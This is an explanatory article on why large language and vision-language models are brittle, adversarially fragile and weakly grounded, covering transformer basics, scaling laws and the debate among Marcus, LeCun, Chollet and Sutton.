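# Brittleness, adversarial fragility and weak symbol grounding in large language and multimodal models

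## What the models are and the three ways they fail

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Both answer questions, write code and operate other software, and both make mistakes that people mostly do not make. Brittleness is the tendency to err on inputs that differ from the training data. Adversarial fragility is the tendency to err when someone slightly alters an input to mislead the model. Weak symbol grounding means that a model's words are poorly connected to the things they are about. Researchers disagree about how far the three weaknesses share a cause and what it would take to remove them.

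### From text to the next token

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Byte pair encoding, a widely used procedure, starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which becomes "high" and "est".

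Training is then a guessing exercise. The probability of a text with tokens w₁ to wₖ splits into a chain of factors:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The model estimates each factor on the right, which is the probability of a token given those before it. Developers train it on up to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. That token serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. The procedure favours any regularity that improves the prediction, whether or not a person would rely on it. During training the model always continues from real text, but in use it continues from its own earlier output.

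Almost all of these models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main steps. In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values: softmax(QKᵀ/√k)V, where k is the length of a key. This lets the vector for "bank" include information from "river" or "money" elsewhere in the sentence. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each position separately. A mask prevents each position from using information from later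 ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the last position's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

### Checkable tasks and chains of thought

A model trained only to predict the next token continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on example answers and on human preferences. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. This works best where a program can do the scoring. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For code, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that the reward comes from running tests. A long proof in ordinary prose is harder to score, although a computer can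 check a proof written in a formal language. A reward that depends only on the final answer is the same for a sound derivation and a lucky shortcut, so a high score does not by itself show that the model reasoned soundly.

A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The answer depends on both the question and these steps. The model makes another pass through the network for each new token, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) summarises studies in which large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks led models to write longer chains and solve harder problems. The computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model, is called inference-time compute. The same model, with the same parameters, can get different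 scores depending on how much inference-time compute a tester allows.

### How an image reaches a language model

A language model reads vectors, so a vision encoder, typically a transformer already trained on images, first has to turn an image into vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the process for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. A last step projects the resulting 256 vectors to the width the language model requires, and they enter the prompt alongside the text tokens. Each of these vectors averages over a region of 56 by 56 pixels, so the language model never receives the image at full resolution.

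Other designs compress less. ZAYA1-VL-8B, a small open model, pools only 2 by 2 patches into one vector (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*). The report also describes the usual training objective, which scores the text the model produces but not the image vectors, so training corrects the model about an image only through words about it. Some newer "native" models drop the separate encoder and process pixels and text in one network.

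Most people use a model through a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its memory and runs its tools. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that some studies of machine cognition examine the bare model and others the whole system. The same distinction matters for failures. If a model cannot multiply two long numbers but its harness includes a calculator, the system gets the product right even though the model still cannot multiply them.

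### Inputs that differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in P(x), how often each input x occurs. Statisticians also use the term for changes in P(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer to x. The two kinds of shift need different remedies.

In the first, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, and a child who has seen only real cats will usually recognize it as one.

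In the second, called concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same question has a different correct answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model with training data from before 2023 may well answer Paris Saint-Germain, though the correct answer has become Inter Miami.

Only the first kind is a fair test of whether a model has learned a task. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) treats P(y|x) as the description of the task, so a model that has learned the task should perform as before when only P(x) changes. However much a model understands, it can't deduce a football transfer that happened after its training ended. It can only get that information through retraining or a search tool. Evidence of brittleness in the sense used here therefore has to come from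 cases where the right answer, or the rule for finding it, stayed the same.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces brittleness in neural networks to shortcut learning, in which the network picks up a statistical association that gives correct answers on the training data for the wrong reasons and then fails elsewhere. The expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules that human specialists wrote by hand, also broke down in situations the specialists had not foreseen. Mitchell attributes those failures to missing common-sense knowledge, which the specialists used without noticing and so never wrote down. This history suggests that explicit rules alone would not cure brittleness.

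Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. For a model trained on much of the web, the term means little unless they specify how the input differs, such as in wording, length, structure or image style. For example, a puzzle may be longer than any in the training data even though every word in it appears there. Conversely, a test that looks new may measure memory because its questions, or near copies of them, are in the training data. This is called contamination. Companies seldom publish the full training data of their commercial models, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from indirect signs.

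### The worst case and the average case

Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for input x gets further from the right answer y. An attacker makes an adversarial example by adding a change d to x, chosen to make L(x + d, y) as large as possible while keeping the size of d within a bound e. The bound should be small enough that a person would still give the original answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) limits the change in each pixel to at most e. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so researchers limit the number of characters or words that change, or require that the meaning stay the same.

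Ordinary testing estimates the average of L(x, y) over typical inputs. A test with random noise r estimates the average of L(x + r, y) over inputs and noise. The adversarial risk has a maximum inside the average:

average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(x + d, y) ]

The last quantity can be very large while the other two are close to zero. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured this gap in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. They used images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1. Two small networks made no errors when the images carried random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but changes computed specifically for each network, with an average size of about 0.06, made every answer wrong. Even random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves the digits hardly readable, left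 about half of them correctly classified.

Geometry explains much of this. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, and an attacker steps straight towards the nearest border. A random step in a space of n dimensions runs almost parallel to that border, with only about 1/√n of its length directed towards it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change to cross the border, provided the border does not curve too much. The factor is 28 for a digit of 784 pixels, and would be around 1,550 for a colour image of 896 by 896 pixels if the curvature condition held. Even an attacker who can search just a random one per cent of the directions needs a change only ten times the minimum.

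Good performance under noise is weak evidence of safety against an attacker. Good performance against an attacker is stronger evidence of safety under noise, but *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains its limits. Worst-case performance over a set of changes is a lower bound on performance for every change in the set, including random ones. It guarantees nothing about natural changes outside the set, such as a switch from photographs to cartoons, which is far outside any bound on pixel changes.

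The usual measure of adversarial fragility is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that produce the intended error under a stated scoring rule. Mądry and colleagues point out that nobody can be certain an attack's search has found the most harmful change, so a low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

### Words and things

Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, as opposed to its connections with other symbols. A model's grounding of the word "cup" is weak to the extent that its use of the word depends on which other words appear with it in text, rather than on a connection to actual cups.

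The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, long before today's language models. Weak grounding is harder to measure than brittleness, which shows as a drop in accuracy, or adversarial fragility, which shows as an attack success rate. Grounding has no agreed score, so researchers have to infer it from a model's behaviour or from the numbers inside its network. Among other things, they search the network for a world model, an internal representation of how a situation works that can predict what an action will do.

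### How the three failures are related

An adversarial input is a distribution shift chosen by an opponent. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) defines the adversary as able to move the test distribution anywhere within a set radius of the training distribution, where the radius measures the adversary's power. The right answer stays the same, so this is a shift of the first kind, in P(x). Ordinary shifts of this kind are not chosen for their effect on the model. A cartoon cat looks very different from any photograph, yet the model may still classify it correctly. An adversarial photograph is almost identical to one the model classifies correctly, but it has been chosen because the model gets it wrong. Progress on ordinary shifts therefore does not imply progress on adversarial ones, or the reverse.

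Weak grounding differs from the other two failures in that some researchers propose it as the cause of both. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) discusses a well-known example in which a small perturbation causes a network to misclassify a photograph of a panda. The paper argues that the network had learned spurious correlations about pandas without grasping what a panda is. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an article that attributes both unexpected errors and undetectable attacks to a lack of understanding.

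The proposal is plausible for brittleness, since a model that understands what cats are should recognise a drawn one. But it can easily become circular. Mitchell infers from the networks' unhuman errors that they do not understand their data, and citing that lack of understanding to explain the same errors would add nothing. Avoiding this requires a measure of grounding that does not rely on the errors. Adversarial examples pose a further difficulty, because the √n gap that Fawzi and colleagues proved holds for linear classifiers, which are too simple to mean anything by "panda". Some of the fragility may therefore come from the geometry of large inputs, regardless of how well a model's concepts are grounded.

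### More of the same, or something missing

In 2021 Mitchell described an open debate over whether more network layers and more training data could produce understanding, "or whether something more fundamental is missing". That is still the central question for each of the three failures discussed here. The terms of the debate have since become less clear, because developers have found other things to scale up besides layers and data.

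Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute spent on training. Some writers also count reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. Two people can therefore both be right when one says scale will not fix a failure and the other says it already has, because the first may mean a bigger network trained on more text and the second may mean the same network with a longer chain of thought.

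The word "architecture" causes similar confusion. Strictly, it means the structure of the network, not its size, its training data or the software around it. Shapourian and colleagues changed the architecture of ZAYA1-VL-8B by letting every image patch attend to every other, whereas most models let a patch attend only to earlier ones. A harness that adds a notebook or a calculator does not change the architecture.

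The hardest cases to classify are neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as programs or logic. If an ordinary transformer solves a problem by writing a program, running it and reading the result, those who think networks lack a necessary ingredient can say the program supplied it. Those who think more training is enough can reply that a standard network learned to write the program. Whether the success counts for or against either side depends on what each side had said was missing, and on whether the claim was about the network or the whole system.

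## The view that an ingredient is missing

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and François Chollet have all argued that larger language models trained on more text would keep failing in unfamiliar situations, but they disagree about what is missing. A result can therefore count against one of their views without counting against the other two. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants a different kind of network that learns from perception, and has argued that symbols can emerge inside a network without anyone building them in. Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library and the ARC series of tests, thinks current models lack the ability to learn new skills efficiently.

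### Rules over variables

Marcus's case goes back to *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), in which he trained very small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had one input unit and one output unit per digit, with ten hidden units between them. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned to copy them. Marcus then trained a network on only the even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it 1111111111, it output 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. Adults whom Marcus asked informally about a five-digit version consistently said that 11111 should give 11111.

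The explanation lies in the training procedure. After each example, it changes the weight of a connection into an output unit by

learning rate × (t − o) × o × (1 − o) × a

where o is the unit's output, t is the output it should have given, and a is the activation of the unit at the other end of the connection. Nothing in the formula refers to the other nine output units, so their success at copying has no effect on the weights into the tenth. The tenth had a target of 0 in every example and learned to give 0. The weights leading out of the last input digit never changed at all, because that digit was always 0, which made a equal to 0.

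Marcus counts an input as outside the "training space" if it has a feature value that never occurred in training, such as a 1 in the last place. On his account, people can handle such inputs because they learn a rule over a variable, f(x) = x for all x. Marcus (2003) compares this rule to the copy operation in a computer's machine language, which works on whatever a memory slot contains. The network had learned something closer to ten separate mappings.

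Marcus argues that more data of the same kind would not help, because a network of this type could learn "an X is an X" for 999 different words and still fail on the thousandth. Related data did not help either. He trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, and then to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers. It failed to reverse the odd ones, despite its earlier practice with a final 1. Contrary to the scaling view, Marcus predicts that failures will persist wherever a rule has to apply to values missing from the training data for that task, however large the data become.

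In the same paper, Marcus conceded that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since no training example contradicted the rule "copy the number, but always end in 0". He also conceded that a network whose structure implemented variables might avoid the problem, so his argument was not against neural networks in general.

The proof covers networks that train each connection independently, with separate weights for each digit, so it does not apply directly to today's models. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and its attention step can carry a token's vector from one place to another whatever the token is. An invented word such as "blicket" also reaches the model as familiar tokens, whereas in Marcus's networks it was a new unit with untrained weights. A weaker version of the worry still applies. When a general rule and a narrower one fit the training data equally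 well, next-token prediction does not guarantee that the model will learn the general one, so experiments are needed to find out whether large models do.

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. It calls neurosymbolic systems the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially for applications that need structured knowledge, explanations and trust. Belle and Marcus describe the field as a "broad church", so their proposal does not commit them to any one design.

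d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, explains what the symbols are supposed to contribute. Suppose a network learns from pictures to tell which of two towers of blocks is taller. If someone can extract from it the rule that whatever exceeds Y also exceeds everything smaller than Y, that rule holds for any number of towers of any height, and for handwritten digits as well. The difficulty is extracting it. d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and says that for large language models it may be impossible. An extracted rule is also only an approximation of what the network does. Logic guarantees the steps that follow from the rule, but if the network learned something false, the rule will be false too.

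Marcus argues in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that hybrids generalise better, citing an experiment in which one beat purely neural models at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. He concedes that the hybrid's builders designed it for that task and that neurosymbolic methods are "not a panacea". In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he says that besides symbols, AI needs better world models, reasoning about time and space, and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. He expects this to take at least a decade.

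OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and tracked them in an algebraic shorthand it invented as it played. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted reports of a genuine advance and called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models.

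That reading is open to challenge. If Astra is an ordinary network that learned to write such notes through training, then training supplied the ingredient that Marcus said it could not. Marcus regrets how little anyone outside OpenAI knows about how the system works. d'Avila Garcez's definition would not settle the matter in Marcus's favour either, because under it a language model is not neurosymbolic merely for taking in and putting out symbols. A system in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it does qualify, but Astra did that only in a separate set-up where ARC Prize gave it a place to run code.

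The remaining part of Marcus's prediction is about reliability. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, Marcus recalls saying that even with more data, models would still have trouble with hallucinations, reasoning, outliers and generalisation. After Astra, he called the robustness of its symbolic abilities the key question. He suspected that it would do best where answers can be checked and would run into many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Experience with the model can refute this prediction.

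### A world model learned from perception

In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, LeCun acknowledged that language models are useful and have superhuman knowledge in text form, but he thinks they lack a basic understanding of physical reality. This claim is weaker than the philosophical claim that meaning requires a body, since a system could in principle learn about the physical world from video.

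His best-known technical argument concerns the way language models produce text. They are autoregressive, which means that each new token depends on the ones already written. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the formula from LeCun's slides for an answer of n tokens, "assuming independence of errors":

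P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun said that training can reduce the error rate but cannot eliminate the problem. He proposed keeping the models' fluency but no longer generating answers one token at a time.

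For small e, the formula is close to exp(−en), so any given model's accuracy should fall exponentially as answers get longer. Even if its assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on length, because a model with a tenth of the error rate can write an answer ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that that implication holds only if errors are both independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked in reply whether a model might correct itself.

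A small change to the model shows how much recovering from errors matters. Suppose that at each step a system goes off track with probability e and, once off track, notices and recovers with probability r. The probability that it is on track then settles at r/(e + r). If e is 1% and r is 10%, this is about 91% after either 100 or 10,000 steps. Recovery is enough when only the final answer has to be right, as when a system makes a mistake in its chain of thought and then corrects it.

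External checking also helps. If a single attempt succeeds 37% of the time and a reliable checker can recognise a success, ten independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time. Formal proofs suit this approach because one invalid step ruins a proof and a computer can detect it. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of 68 open mathematical problems with computer-checked proofs, at up to 300 dollars an attempt.

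LeCun's argument still applies where recovery is impossible, because r is then 0 and the chance of staying on track is again (1 − e)ⁿ. A software agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't return to the correct path, and a model that doesn't notice a mistake will build on it. But the argument can also support remedies other than LeCun's. d'Avila Garcez starts from the same accumulation of errors and concludes that models need symbols, because a chain of exact rules (A implies B, B implies C) loses no accuracy however long it gets.

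LeCun's remedy is a world model that learns from perception. He left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and is now pursuing the idea at AMI Labs, a company with $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He favours a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns part of a scene, such as the first seconds of a video, into a vector, and does the same for the part that follows. Another network learns to predict the second vector from the first. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Predicting a vector lets the system leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. If the system also receives a proposed action as input, it can predict the outcomes of several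 actions and choose among them.

If LeCun is right, such a system should handle physical situations in which much larger language models fail, and more text should not close the gap. The scaling view gives no reason to expect either. The evidence so far is thin. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 supported the JEPA training target but also found that current models are still brittle. In September AMI was still sharing little about its work, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end.

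### Efficiency at learning new skills

If two chess players are equally strong, but one has played fifty games and the other five million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, at least at chess. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a high test score alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since developers can increase a system's skill by adding training data. One would expect a system that relies on stored skill to be brittle, because in a new situation it has to learn something on the spot.

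Chollet's assessment of language models has changed more than Marcus's or LeCun's. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In a keynote that August, he argued that language models could not scale to AGI and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes, according to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*.

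By January 2025 a newer system had passed the first ARC test. Chollet wrote, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that passing it demonstrates "non-zero fluid intelligence" and something beyond "pure memorized skill". He added that passing gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence. This was a real but limited concession, because he had mainly criticized pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later that year, Chollet (2025) still maintained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

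Chollet made a larger concession over ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series, which puts a system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI would need many more actions than people, even in games it managed to solve. This prediction followed clearly from Chollet's theory, but it was wrong. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Pixel Magazine reports that Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he brought forward his forecast for AGI.

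ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The number of actions measures how much experience a system needs inside a new game, but leaves out everything it learned beforehand. By this measure, Astra learned more efficiently than most of the people who took the test, though it could still be called a far less efficient learner than a person if all its training counts as experience. The result also does not show that pretraining alone would have been enough, since Astra reasons at length before it acts.

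## The view that more compute, data and training will close the gaps

The best-known case for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from the history of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. In his account, building in human knowledge helps in the short run, but progress then levels off and a simpler method using far more computation overtakes the specialized one.

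In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves beat the best Go players. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that contained hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only methods for discovering structure, and no ideas about space, objects or symmetry, whereas Marcus wants to build in some of those ideas.

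This is an induction from past cases, and it favours a kind of method without guaranteeing that any current method is the right one. People who cite the essay in support of larger language models go further than Sutton, who has never been sure that these models qualify. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this use of the essay in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton replied that language models do exploit massive computation, but are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. In July 2026 he founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

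### What the scaling law predicts

The quantitative case comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not completely predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training it for a finite time on a finite sample.

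Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph. They found that the published constants fitted these points poorly, mostly because the original paper had rounded the constants, but also because the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Multiplying N by ten therefore multiplies the size term by 10^(−0.3478), or about 0.45, and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

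| Parameters | Training tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.182 | 0.075 | 2.074 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Increasing a model from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, which raises the (geometric) average probability it gives to the right token from 12.6% to 13.9%. The next tenfold increase brings less than half as much improvement.

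Such small changes in loss can accompany large differences in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, with their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens and used about as much compute to train. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A panel of forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023, more than a year later, to score 63.4%. Small differences in optimiser and data mix may have contributed to Chinchilla's gain over Gopher. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

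It is less certain how far the formula can be extrapolated. van Duijn and colleagues say that an earlier law, from 2020, extrapolated from the early stages of training, which led developers to build models that were too large for their data. The newer advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio barely changes with compute C because it varies as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), and a and b are nearly equal. With the corrected exponents, a hundredfold rise in compute changes the ratio by only about 11%. The loss itself is harder to predict, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula did worse the further it extrapolated in compute.

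The more important limit for these failures is that L measures loss only on text like the training data. A network trained only on even numbers can have almost no loss on them and still get every odd number wrong, as Marcus's did. L is also an average, so it can fall while the worst case, which an attacker looks for, stays the same.

### The premise about broad data

Anyone who expects scaling to cure brittleness must therefore also assume that sufficiently broad training data leave little outside the distribution. For example, a large part of the web contains cartoon cats as well as photographs of cats, so moving from photographs to cartoons is not a distribution shift for a model trained on it.

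Training data cannot cover every case. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, several million times the number of tokens in a training set of 14 trillion, so a model that multiplies every pair correctly must have learned a procedure. A stronger argument for more data is that varied examples rule out narrow procedures. Marcus's network could learn the rule "always end in 0" only because its training data contained no odd numbers.

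Sutton himself described this mechanism when Patel asked about models that solve Olympiad mathematics. He said that sometimes the only way to get some of the problems right is to find something that gets all of them right, but he would not call this generalisation. He argued that when several solutions fit the training data, nothing in gradient descent, the usual optimisation procedure, favours the one that carries over to new cases. That is a weakness in the premise, though a user who gets a correct answer to a new problem has little reason to care whether it is called generalisation.

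Sutton also rejects the idea that training can supply everything a model needs beforehand. People become useful in a job by learning what a particular client likes and how a particular company works, and nobody could have put all that into a dataset. Broad training data alone is also a weak defence against an attacker, who can search for whatever the data missed.

### Three things to scale

The scaling law describes pretraining with more parameters and more text, and the obvious constraint is the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Sutton said in a July 2026 speech that many sources of high-quality data had run out (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder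 also consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks eases this constraint, because the model's own attempts become the data. In the 2025 interview, Patel made the case for building it on top of a language model, since pretraining enables the model to get some answers right from the start. A model that never succeeds gets a reward of 0 every time and has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, and training can then make that kind of answer more likely. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn those of an action in the physical world. So this version of scaling closes the gaps in general only if skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks.

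The formula above has no term for inference-time compute, but using more of it resembles the search that Sutton praises alongside learning in his essay. Whatever the model works out this way stays in its context, the text it is currently processing, and is lost afterwards unless the harness saves it. Sutton wants what a system learns on the job to change the network itself.

### The track record and the forecasts

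Supporters of scaling also point out how often sceptics have been wrong. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk that extrapolates from past trends, notes that AI took until 2015 to reach human level on a benchmark from 1998, and has reached it on newer benchmarks in less and less time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics name a feat that would change their minds and then, once a machine has done it, say that nobody ever doubted it could. The complaint is fair against anyone who changes the test after seeing the result, which Chollet did not do when his prediction about ARC-AGI-3 failed. But the feats Aaronson has in mind, such as solving famous mathematical problems, show how well a system can do at its best and don't measure brittleness, which concerns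 how badly it does when a familiar task changes slightly.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and he changed his forecast in large part because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel concedes that the gains lean towards work that is easy to verify, but he argues that AI research is also easy to verify, since a developer can test whether a new training recipe produces a better model without having a theory of why.

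This differs from the claim that today's models need only be bigger. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) still maintains that models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. His forecast depends on AI systems speeding up the research that would supply whatever is missing. Someone could accept that forecast and still agree with Marcus or LeCun that an ingredient is missing today.

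Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the corrected scaling law, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster on the other side of the discussion, puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep accelerating their own progress by many orders of magnitude. A long forecast is poor evidence that someone thinks the design is flawed, since Erdil still expects models to improve. He predicts that AI will beat any video game on the Steam store within the next year and will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

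### Between the camps

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

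The finding has more than one possible explanation. One is that developers have no good reward for open-ended work, in which case a better way of scoring research papers might narrow the gap without changing the model's architecture. The gap also differs from brittleness in the strict sense, because writing a research paper can be a familiar task and still be hard to do well.

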